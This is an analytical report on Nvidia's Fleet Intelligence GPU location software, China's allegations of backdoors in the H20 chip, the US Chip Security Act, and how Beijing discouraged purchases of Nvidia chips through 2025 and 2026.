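The software Nvidia announced in December 2025 later became Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program called an agent on each host computer. The agent collects data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, and customers see the results on a web page. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a near-real-time view of all the machines a customer has enrolled, but machines without the agent do not appear.

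Most of the data is about running a data centre efficiently. It covers power use, temperature, memory, errors, software settings and the performance of links between chips. By May 2026, Nvidia had made the service generally available. According to a summary on daily.dev, it is free for owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

The service can also estimate a GPU's location. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that the service relies on network data and the system's configuration, not on satellite positioning or a special chip in the GPU. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service uses communication delays, as ping-based checks do. TechSpot overstates the data's precision by writing that it can "pinpoint" each GPU.

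Configuration data is less reliable than a network delay because an administrator may simply have typed it in. It is good enough to help a company find equipment it has lost track of, but not to catch an owner who is lying.

Attestation makes lying harder because the chip itself has to prove its identity. But according to the daily.dev summary, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer generations. The H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation. Unless Nvidia has extended the feature since May 2026, the service has to rely on what the host computer reports about an H20, and a dishonest owner could alter that. Nvidia's location software is therefore weaker on the chip named in the CAC's allegations than on the chips the US most wants to keep out of China.

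Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can't turn off a GPU. Converge Digest describes the data collection as "read-only", meaning that the software can't change the GPU's settings or the system's behaviour. TechSpot reports that Nvidia could see its chips in a prohibited region but could not disable them. Both outlets are repeating Nvidia's description, which outsiders can partly check because the company has published the agent's source code.

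Fleet Intelligence comes close to what Reber had called responsible software in August 2025. Customers chose whether to install it, knew what it did and could remove it. It also showed that Nvidia could collect location information from its chips without adding hardware. No more than five months earlier, the CAC's notice had called tracking technology mature. That claim looks more reasonable in hindsight, even though the H20 did not come with the software.

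### Foster's account of private talks

Foster says Nvidia privately considers the Chip Security Act workable, based on technical discussions he had with the company's representatives. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

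Foster sponsors the bill, so he benefits from reporting that its main industrial opponent thinks it is practical. It is also unclear what the representatives thought they could do, because the bill by then also accepted inspections, which any large manufacturer could arrange. The discussions were technical, which suggests they were about electronic checks, but Foster's remark doesn't confirm this.

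His account is still believable because it fits what Nvidia has done and written. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". By November 2026, Nvidia had for months been offering software that estimates location. The private remark is embarrassing because the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had told Congress in March that the bill's tracking mandates were "potentially infeasible".

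A company that says "we can do this" means it could build or switch on the feature, so none of this is an admission that Nvidia was already tracking chips secretly. Foster also told the magazine that he planned a stricter bill for the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and a system to verify that licence before the chip could connect. He would have no need to propose this if Nvidia's chips already had such a system and the government could use it.

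### From optional software to a requirement

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia soon had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed on 6 November 2026 in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company could refuse, but it would lose the benefits of partner status.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader rule that will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Nvidia staff will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the products are where they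 should be.

Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese report, Nvidia also didn't specify all the customers affected or whether they would have to install the software on older machines. Taken literally, "non-US" includes Chinese neoclouds with H20s, but nothing in the announcement shows that Nvidia intends to apply the rule in China. The same report cautions against treating Fleet Intelligence as a GPS device built into the GPU or a remote shutdown system, a distinction the CAC drew less carefully in its notice.

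Some customers may accept the software because it could help them get chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional base in Malaysia. BIS had just begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Rudometkin worried about delays for honest customers, but he said his company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. The company would be agreeing voluntarily, but it might otherwise lose sales.

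### Huang's testimony

Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent chip smuggling (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A year earlier the company had presented the software mainly as a way to run data centres efficiently. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

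Huang's phrase "detect and prevent" is probably too strong. A smuggler would not install the agent on stolen machines. The software can help if a cloud company has to enrol every GPU it buys, because missing ones would then stand out. But Nvidia would still need to know how many chips the company had received, and someone would have to trace the missing ones. Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

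Huang blamed part of the difficulty on the long supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres. He said there are "sources of leakages" along the way, according to a transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). But he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

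The senators also questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the boxes, but that he had not believed the company was diverting chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about this and said chips he claimed to have counted were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai.

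Nvidia opened boxes at Megaspeed and relied on visits and impressions, which is evidence that it had no hidden way to locate all its chips in 2025. With such a system, it could have settled the question remotely before it became a scandal. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company with a secret tracker might have done the same checks to protect the secret. It also isn't evidence against a backdoor that an intelligence agency had installed without telling Nvidia.

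### Whether Nvidia contradicted itself

| What Nvidia said in 2025 | What happened later | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Its chips have no backdoors that allow remote access or control | Fleet Intelligence collects data from GPUs after their owners install it | No, because owners know about it and, by Nvidia's account, it can't control the chip |
| Its chips have no kill switches | Foster plans a bill to require a licence check before a GPU can operate | No, because this is a proposal for a new function |
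| Its chips have no hardware tracking technology | Nvidia's software estimates their location | No, but only because the denial was limited to hardware |
| Acceptable software is optional and under the user's control | Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence | Partly, because those companies will know about it but may not be free to refuse |

Nvidia's factual denials have held up so far. The Fleet Intelligence requirement doesn't show that the H20 had a secret tracker in July 2025, because the software came later, runs on the host and has to be installed by the customer. The software is also very different from a kill switch, and neither Foster's account nor Huang's testimony indicates that Nvidia can disable a chip remotely.

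Nvidia changed its position on consent. In August 2025 Reber defended monitoring as optional and controlled by users. But a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for nearly all its chips has little control over a tool that Nvidia requires. The neocloud can read the agent's code and watch what it sends, which it could not do with a hidden backdoor, but it can't easily withhold evidence of its machines' location from the US government.

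For a Chinese customer, this makes Nvidia's future terms of sale more important than a tracker hidden in the H20. Nvidia could openly ask for location data, as it will from neoclouds elsewhere, and Congress could require it to. Chinese authorities would know about that demand in advance and could forbid companies to comply. They would have no warning of a hidden shutdown function, but after sixteen months there is still no public evidence that the H20 has one.

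## How did Chinese authorities use the security concern to discourage purchases?

Chinese authorities never announced a ban on the H20. Around the time of the summons, they wrote to companies and called some of them in to ask whether Nvidia's hardware was secure and why they needed a foreign chip. By September 2025, the CAC was reportedly ordering companies to cancel purchases of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and the reported reason was no longer security.

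The summons is the only one of these steps that a Chinese agency made public. Journalists learned of the others from anonymous sources.

| Date | Step | Who acted | Order or advice? | Was security the stated reason? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Summons of Nvidia | CAC | A demand for an explanation | Yes | Official notice |
| Weeks before 12 August 2025 | Notices about the H20 | Chinese authorities, not further identified | Advice, strongest for government and security work | Partly, alongside the use of domestic chips | Anonymous |
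| Weeks before 12 August 2025 | Meetings with large technology companies | CAC and other agencies | Questions by most accounts, an order to suspend purchases by one | Partly, alongside the use of domestic chips | Anonymous |
| Week of 18 August 2025 | Pause in H20 production | Nvidia | Neither, it was a company decision | No, Nvidia mentioned market conditions | Anonymous; Nvidia did not confirm it |
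| Week of 15 September 2025 | Instruction on the RTX Pro 6000D | CAC | Order | No, the reported reason was that Chinese chips had caught up | Anonymous |
| January 2026 | Halt to some H200 orders | "Beijing", agency not named | A request | No security reason is known | Anonymous |

### The notices about the H20

The notices that Bloomberg Government reported on 12 August 2025 went to a range of companies over several weeks. The full story, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people familiar with Beijing's policy discussions. They said the guidance was strongest for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies, and that the notices were not an outright ban.

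Bloomberg did not identify the agency that sent them. The CAC and the industry ministry did not reply to its requests for comment. The CAC is a plausible sender because it had just summoned Nvidia.

According to one source, officials used some of the letters to ask companies why they bought H20s over local alternatives, whether the purchases were necessary, and whether they had found any security issues in Nvidia's hardware. The last question suggests that officials were still collecting evidence, although the CAC's notice had treated serious problems as established. A regulator that could already demonstrate a backdoor would have had less need to ask customers about security issues.

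Some companies may have received a private warning by letter before the summons and the CAC's public accusation. The period given for the letters, "the past few weeks" before 12 August, could reach back into July, when Nvidia announced that it expected to sell the H20 in China again.

Bloomberg compared the guidance to Beijing's restrictions on Tesla cars and Apple iPhones, which limited their use in certain institutions and locations but did not stop their sale. One person with direct knowledge said officials had begun to discuss extending the stricter chip guidance to more settings.

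Another source said Beijing's push also affected AI accelerators from Nvidia's American rival AMD, though it was unclear whether any letter named AMD's MI308 chip. The CAC had accused only Nvidia in its notice of 31 July, so a backdoor in the H20 could not fully explain guidance that also covered AMD.

Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", without disputing the strictest part of the guidance. The reply was also of little help to a private company trying to judge whether the regulator would later object to it running customers' data on H20s.

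### What officials asked the technology companies

Reuters reported on the same day that officials had met Chinese companies, including some of Nvidia's largest customers, to ask why they needed its chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, which carries the Reuters story, authorities had called in companies including Tencent and ByteDance, and the CAC and other agencies had also met Baidu and smaller companies. The Financial Times similarly reported that Beijing was demanding that companies justify their H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware.

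One source said officials at these meetings worried that documents Nvidia had asked its customers to submit for US government review might contain sensitive information, such as client data. The CAC's notice had not included this concern. The risk does not depend on a backdoor, because customers would be sending the information themselves. It is also much easier to check, since an official could read the form to see what it asked for. Nobody had shown that the H20 secretly sent anything, so the paperwork concern had the firmest basis of the security concerns reported that August.

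The reports conflict on whether officials gave an order. Reuters' sources said officials had not told companies to stop buying H20s. The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all Nvidia purchases, citing data security. The order reportedly came at a meeting with more than a dozen companies, shortly after Washington reversed its block on the H20. Reuters could not immediately confirm this. According to a later Reuters story, *China urges local firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips over security concerns*, The Information reported that the suspension would last until the CAC had finished investigating the chips' potential security risks.

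The Wall Street Journal's account was closer to The Information's. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Journal reported that the government was requiring a security review of Nvidia's processors and urging companies to buy Chinese chips in the meantime. The CAC did not announce a formal review of the H20 like the one it conducted on Micron, so the word "review" here does not necessarily refer to that procedure.

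Bloomberg and Reuters both found that there was no general ban, and Bloomberg had an unusually large number of sources, so most companies more likely received advice than an order in August. But the accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a company whose regulator told it to "wait until we have finished our inquiry" could describe this to one journalist as a suspension and to another as a request.

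If the CAC did tie a suspension to its inquiry, the suspension had no end date. The precaution sounded temporary, but it could have continued until the CAC announced a conclusion, which it had still not done by December 2026.

### Why an unproven concern affects buyers

A purchasing manager does not have to believe that the H20 has a backdoor. It is enough to think that officials might later rule against the chip. Suppose a company would save 100 million yuan by using H20s instead of Chinese chips, but would lose 1 billion yuan if a ruling forced it to remove them and rebuild its systems. The purchase stops being worthwhile when the chance of such a ruling reaches:

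100 million ÷ 1 billion = 10%

These figures are invented, but real buyers make the same kind of comparison. By making public allegations about the chip, the CAC could raise a company's estimate of that chance without proving anything about the hardware. The Micron case made the danger credible because some of Micron's customers had to remove its products.

The manager also has to think about blame, and people in that position will often accept a worse chip to avoid it. If a Chinese chip performs badly, many other companies share the same technical problem, but a manager who buys a foreign chip that turns out to be insecure has ignored the regulator's warning.

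The letters' question about security issues made this harder. Reporting a problem would give officials a reason to restrict the chip, while a company that reported none would be vouching for hardware and firmware it could not fully inspect, and officials could later hold that answer against it. Admitting that it had never checked would have been little better, if at all.

Officials also required companies to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Companies normally choose chips for price and performance without having to justify the choice to the authorities. The CAC also supervises these companies' apps, algorithms and handling of personal data, so a company might give up a chip purchase to avoid a dispute with the agency.

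Some companies had good reasons to buy Nvidia chips. Homin Lee of the bank Lombard Odier told Bloomberg that Chinese chips were improving dramatically but might be less versatile for certain kinds of work. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought Beijing was using "regulatory uncertainty" while still allowing purchases that met actual demand. If he is right, the guidance mainly discouraged orders that companies would struggle to justify.

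State-linked buyers had less freedom to ignore the guidance because their managers answer to the government as both owner and regulator, and many of these buyers run critical infrastructure to which a failed cybersecurity review would apply. The guidance also reached private companies doing government work. A cloud company serving both ministries and shops would have had to separate its machines to keep H20s away from the ministries' data and be able to prove it had done so, which would have made buying fewer H20s the simpler option.

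For some of these users, the advice later became a ban. Global Trade Alert (2025), which records trade restrictions around the world, lists a reported Chinese ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres under the date 5 November 2025. The entry covers all foreign AI chips, so the ban did not depend on a finding against Nvidia.

Even so, not every state-linked buyer reportedly stayed away from Nvidia. In November 2026, journalists asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not aware of the case. The university is a public institution under China's industry ministry and does military research, so it is the kind of user for which a backdoor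 would matter most. If the reports are right, someone there judged the chips worth the risk or did not take the warnings seriously.

### From the production pause to the RTX Pro 6000D

In July 2025 Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets and warned customers that demand might exceed supply, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. On 21 August The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the messages, that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the chip. Reuters relayed the report. The suppliers were Amkor Technology, which packages the chip, and Samsung Electronics, which makes its memory. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Asks Samsung, Amkor, and Foxconn to Pause H20 Production* (2025) also lists the electronics manufacturer Foxconn.

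Nvidia, not a Chinese agency, ordered this pause. According to Bloomberg's summary, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Nvidia gave the instruction after Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20. The two reports came nine days apart, which makes a connection likely, but Nvidia did not confirm one. A spokesperson said only that the company constantly managed its supply chain "to address market conditions", which could refer to Beijing's guidance or an ordinary surplus of stock. The pause also doesn't show how much of the buyers' reluctance came from fear of a backdoor and how much from pressure to buy Chinese chips.

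Jensen Huang addressed the security questions in Taiwan the next day. DW's *黄仁勋闪访台积电* (2025) reports him saying that China had asked about backdoors, that Nvidia had made it very clear the H20 had none, and that demand from Chinese customers was very large. It does not report him saying that the CAC had accepted Nvidia's answer, which would have been useful for those customers to know.

The CAC then took a much firmer step in the week of 15 September, when it told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia designed this workstation chip, which companies can repurpose for AI, to avoid triggering US export restrictions. Several of the companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous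 because the decision was not public, but the Financial Times had three sources of its own, so the instruction is better supported than The Information's account of an August suspension.

This time the reported reason was chip performance, not security. Regulators had recently concluded that Chinese AI processors had caught up with the products Nvidia could sell in China, according to a Financial Times report cited in CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*. Tom's Hardware's *China bans its biggest tech companies from acquiring Nvidia chips, says report* gives the same explanation and says the comparison included the H20. The CAC is responsible for internet content, cybersecurity and data, yet its strictest reported instruction rested on a judgement about chip performance. Its public accusation about security had led mostly to questions and advice.

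Companies may still have been thinking of the earlier warnings when they cancelled. They would also have had little reason to ask for a security justification, since they must obey a CAC order regardless of the reason given.

The September order was about the RTX Pro 6000D, but some reports made it sound broader. The Financial Times first wrote that the CAC had told companies to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Bloomberg's corrected opening still described an instruction to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, and the article specified the model only further down. Tom's Hardware's headline also described a ban on acquiring Nvidia chips.

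By May 2026 the guidance seemed to be wider. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes instructions to the largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. It presents the case for them in terms of alternatives from the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon. No agency has published these instructions either.

### The H200

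Chinese officials had a better opportunity to raise concerns about backdoors with the H200 than with the H20. The H200 is fast enough to fall under the Chip Security Act, which the H20 probably was not. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so anyone who seriously suspected a hidden function in the H20 had reason to suspect one in the H200. Nvidia had also announced its location software in December 2025, weeks before Chinese companies were deciding whether to buy the H200.

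There is no public evidence that officials used the security concern to discourage purchases. In January 2026 The Information reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders that week, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. The same report said Beijing was expected to require purchases of Chinese AI chips. Global Trade Alert lists a reported restriction on H200 purchases under 14 January. Neither source names an agency or attributes the decision to a security risk.

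The CAC published its accusation about the H20 within three weeks of Nvidia announcing the chip's return, but no similar notice about the H200 had appeared by early December 2026. This counts against the idea that the regulator saw remote shutdown as an urgent danger in Nvidia's chips generally. Officials may still have raised backdoors in private, as they reportedly raised other security worries in August 2025, and short accounts from anonymous sources could easily leave this out.

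### Chinese reactions to tracking in 2026

The CAC had cited American calls for chip tracking in its case against Nvidia. When Senate negotiators added the Chip Security Act to the defence bill in July 2026, Liu Chang, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and of damaging global supply chains. In the statement Chow quotes, he did not repeat the CAC's argument. He was responding to all three bills in the package, so his complaint is little evidence of Beijing's view of location checks.

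The foreign ministry used similar language in November. On the 3rd, a journalist asked about a report that Nvidia required some data-centre partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Mao Ning called for fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cooperation, according to Wang's *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026). On the 12th, in her answer about the university's H200s, she objected to the United States "overstretching" the concept of national security. On the 13th, a Bloomberg reporter asked about American efforts to stop Chinese companies from using US computing power abroad. Mao said China opposed the abuse of export controls, according to 凤凰网's *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应* (2026). She did not mention backdoors or tracking in any of these answers.

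The complaint about overstretching would have been awkward to make alongside the accusation against the H20, because the CAC had itself invoked security against a commercial product without publishing evidence. But the foreign ministry was already talking about the stability of the chip supply chain on 12 August 2025, when the H20 notices became public and the accusation was less than two weeks old, so its silence on backdoors is not a sign that Beijing had changed its mind. Silence from the CAC means more, and the agency is not known to have commented on the 2026 bills.

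Chinese technology media were more willing to discuss remote shutdown. On 13 November 2026 the news site 快科技 covered Representative Foster's planned bill under a headline that said chips with tracking could be switched off at will (*芯片装追踪说关就关* (2026)). The article said the core aim was remote shutdown, and that the system could lock a GPU found without a licence or in an embargoed region. Foster had described a licence check before a GPU could operate, so this was a strong but not absurd reading of his plan. The article also said existing tracking technology could find a chip but not stop anyone from using it. It presented shutdown as something an American politician wanted to add, and did not claim that the H20 already had it.

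Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds drew a calm response. *英伟达要求新云公司追踪芯片位置* (2026), from Caixin, a leading Chinese business news outlet, described the requirement as an anti-smuggling measure and made no accusation. 快科技's headline was more excitable. It said Nvidia was "forcing" overseas customers to install a location tool and that 100,000 chips were already being monitored. But 快科技's article, carried by 凤凰网, was the one that included the caution about GPS and remote shutdown.

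Beijing is not known to have responded officially to the requirement by 5 December. On 3 December, three days after Nvidia's announcement, Mao said China's position on US chip controls was "consistent", but she was answering a question on a different matter. According to Sina's *美议员称黄仁勋在听证会上承认，英伟达有一些芯片被转移到中国* (2026), an AFP reporter had asked about lawmakers' claims that Huang had admitted some Nvidia chips were diverted to China. The state broadcaster's version, CCTV News' *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026), said only that the question was about Huang's closed hearing and did not mention the diverted chips.

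The next day Qian Yaxu, a Chinese academic at Southwest Jiaotong University, told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that nobody could fully trace the final user of every chip, so American export controls would fail and even backfire (*黄仁勋听证会背后博弈*, 2026). In July 2025 the CAC had called the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips mature and treated this as a reason to distrust the company's products. The two claims are compatible, since finding a chip is much easier than finding out who is using it.

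## Did the US proposals change Beijing's policy or give it a justification?

Beijing used the US proposals to justify its accusation against Nvidia, but they probably did little to change its policy on buying chips. Chinese regulators were already steering companies away from the H20 in September 2024, more than seven months before Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act.

The CAC's notice mentions the US lawmakers' calls for tracking. No public document shows whether Beijing would have acted differently without the proposals, but people have offered several explanations for its behaviour, and these predict different things about what officials did before and after the summons.

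### Four explanations

Some Chinese officials may simply have feared American control over the chips. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, cites sources close to the CAC who described warnings that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. Their account is the best evidence of real fear, although people close to a regulator may want its actions to look sincere. Chen, who writes for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, also says the agency wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chipmakers. Bloomberg's August 2025 story, republished by Advisor Perspectives, listed tracking and remote shutdown as one of Beijing's two concerns.

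Beijing was also concerned with supporting Chinese chipmakers. Rhodium Group argued before the summons that Beijing wanted to end its dependence on American technology whatever Washington decided about the H20. Lennart Heim of RAND thought Beijing was creating a "captive market" just large enough to absorb what Huawei could supply. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced AI models, which gave Beijing a good reason to stop short of a ban.

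Beijing may also have wanted leverage in trade talks. Asia Times reported that the summons came two days after American and Chinese negotiators finished a round of talks in Sweden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had presented the H20 as half of an exchange, saying "as the Chinese deliver their magnets, then the H20s will come off". Beijing publicly indicated that the H20 was not part of any deal. If it could show that it didn't need the chip, Washington would find it harder to ask for something in return. Chen thought China was presenting itself as a buyer that could refuse to buy.

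Lutnick is also central to the explanation based on anger. On 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia announced the H20's return, he told CNBC that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best products. He said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks "insulting". According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which summarises that report, the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) then pushed companies harder to buy Chinese chips.

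Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on how much Lutnick's words influenced Beijing. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* says they motivated its decision to restrict the H20, while Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* says they intensified an effort that had been under way for several years. Tom's Hardware also notes that Lutnick's word "addicted" has cultural undertones in China, presumably because British traders sold opium there in the 19th century.

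The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Fear of US control, prompted by the proposals | Support for Chinese chipmakers | Leverage in trade talks | Anger at Lutnick | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials discourage Nvidia purchases before May 2025? | No | Yes | Perhaps, during disputes | No | Yes, from September 2024 |
| Did the pressure reach chips that nobody had accused? | Yes, if they were American | Yes, if Chinese chips could replace them | Yes, if Washington cared about the sales | Perhaps, for a while | Yes |
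| Did Beijing allow H200 purchases in early 2026? | No | Only where Chinese chips fell short | Yes, if relations improved | Perhaps, once tempers had cooled | Yes, with conditions, but few chips arrived |
| Did its position harden when the bill advanced? | Yes | No | Perhaps, in retaliation | No | No clear sign by July; December is too recent |

### Before May 2025

Strong early evidence suggests that the US proposals gave Beijing a justification rather than changed its policy. *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024) reported that regulators had issued guidance discouraging companies from using the H20. The guidance was not a ban, and officials still tolerated some foreign chips. They wanted to help Chinese chipmakers and prepare companies for further US restrictions. The August 2025 notices fit almost the same description, apart from the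 backdoor allegation.

The NDRC was applying separate pressure through energy rules. Rhodium Group says rules introduced in 2024 technically barred data centres from installing the H20. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Quartz, that the commission had advised companies including Alibaba and Tencent not to buy the chip. But officials were not strictly enforcing the rules, and large Chinese companies had increased their H20 orders after the AI start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January.

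The commission may have genuinely wanted to save electricity, since the H20's reduced computing power makes it inefficient for an Nvidia chip on some measures. But companies' electricity costs rose after Beijing barred certain Nvidia chips, because the Chinese alternatives used more energy. That autumn, local governments cut energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that used Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Officials therefore put supporting Chinese chipmakers ahead of saving electricity when the two goals conflicted.

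Senior officials were friendlier in public. Fortune reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng told Jensen Huang in April 2025 that China welcomed American companies, including Nvidia, to deepen their presence in its market. He Lifeng was also China's negotiator at the July trade talks, so he had diplomatic reasons to be welcoming while other officials advised companies against Nvidia's chips.

The policy was already in place before the Chip Security Act and Lutnick's interview, so neither could have started it. More general security fears could have contributed, since Beijing had restricted Micron's products on security grounds in 2023 and American researchers were writing about controls inside chips by January 2024. But the reported aims of the 2024 guidance did not include protection from tracking or remote shutdown.

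### Chips that nobody had accused

The CAC named only the H20 in its notice, but the pressure soon spread to AMD's accelerators and Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, and then to all foreign AI chips in state data-centre projects, according to a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis. Chinese customs reportedly added the RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Nvidia sells that card to gamers and 3D artists, though AI developers also use it.

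An official who distrusted the American government would have reason to distrust all these products, so fear remains a possible explanation. But no agency is known to have publicly alleged a backdoor in any of them. The state data-centre guidance fits security and industrial motives equally well, because government computers are where a security official would most want to avoid foreign chips and where an industrial planner could most easily create demand for Chinese ones.

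Beijing had other grounds for acting against Nvidia. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) reports that, only days before news of the RTX Pro 6000D instruction, the authorities found that the company had broken antitrust law. Within seven weeks of the summons, Chinese agencies had used security, competition law and the quality of domestic chips as grounds for acting against Nvidia. The antitrust case was older than the summons, so these actions need not have been coordinated, but officials clearly didn't need the tracking proposals as a reason to act.

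### The H200

The H200 is the most useful test of whether fear of tracking or support for Chinese chipmakers drove Beijing's decisions. It is about six times as powerful as the H20 and, unlike the H20, would clearly fall under the Chip Security Act. Fear of American tracking should therefore have made officials more reluctant to allow the H200 than the H20, while a desire to protect Huawei should have made them more willing, because Chinese chips could rival the H20 but were far behind the H200.

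Beijing approved some purchases while the bill was before Congress. In early January 2026, customs officials had told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. By the end of the month, authorities had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*. The same sources said the government was still deciding on the conditions.

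MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported one of them, a fixed ratio between purchases of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If the 70 refers to Nvidia's share and the ratio counts individual chips, 400,000 H200s would require:

400,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 171,000 Chinese chips

That would guarantee many sales for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. It would do little to stop anyone from disabling the H200s, though a company with both kinds would still have its Chinese chips.

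Few H200s arrived in the following months. One of Reuters' sources said the Chinese licences were so restrictive that customers were not turning approvals into orders. Washington was also partly responsible, since in February Nvidia had not accepted American conditions on checking its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Nvidia had still delivered no chips after the Commerce Department cleared ten Chinese buyers, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The January approvals show that Beijing was willing to accept some H200s, and the lack of deliveries doesn't show that it later changed its mind.

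In July 2026 Chinese officials again told leading AI companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gave a possible total of fewer than 200,000 and attributed the decision partly to soaring demand for AI processors. Companies had to state how many they needed and why. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training advanced models while Chinese manufacturers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, also thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

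Security was also part of the H200 debate, though the evidence is thin. The Straits Times says Beijing had cited a cybersecurity risk from American chips as well as the danger to its own industry. It doesn't say which officials raised the risk or whether they meant tracking, remote shutdown or something else. For some companies, the need for computing power eventually outweighed the security risk.

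James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. This arrangement fits both security fears and industrial policy, because an H200 in Malaysia can't endanger a data centre in Shanghai or take the place of a Chinese chip there.

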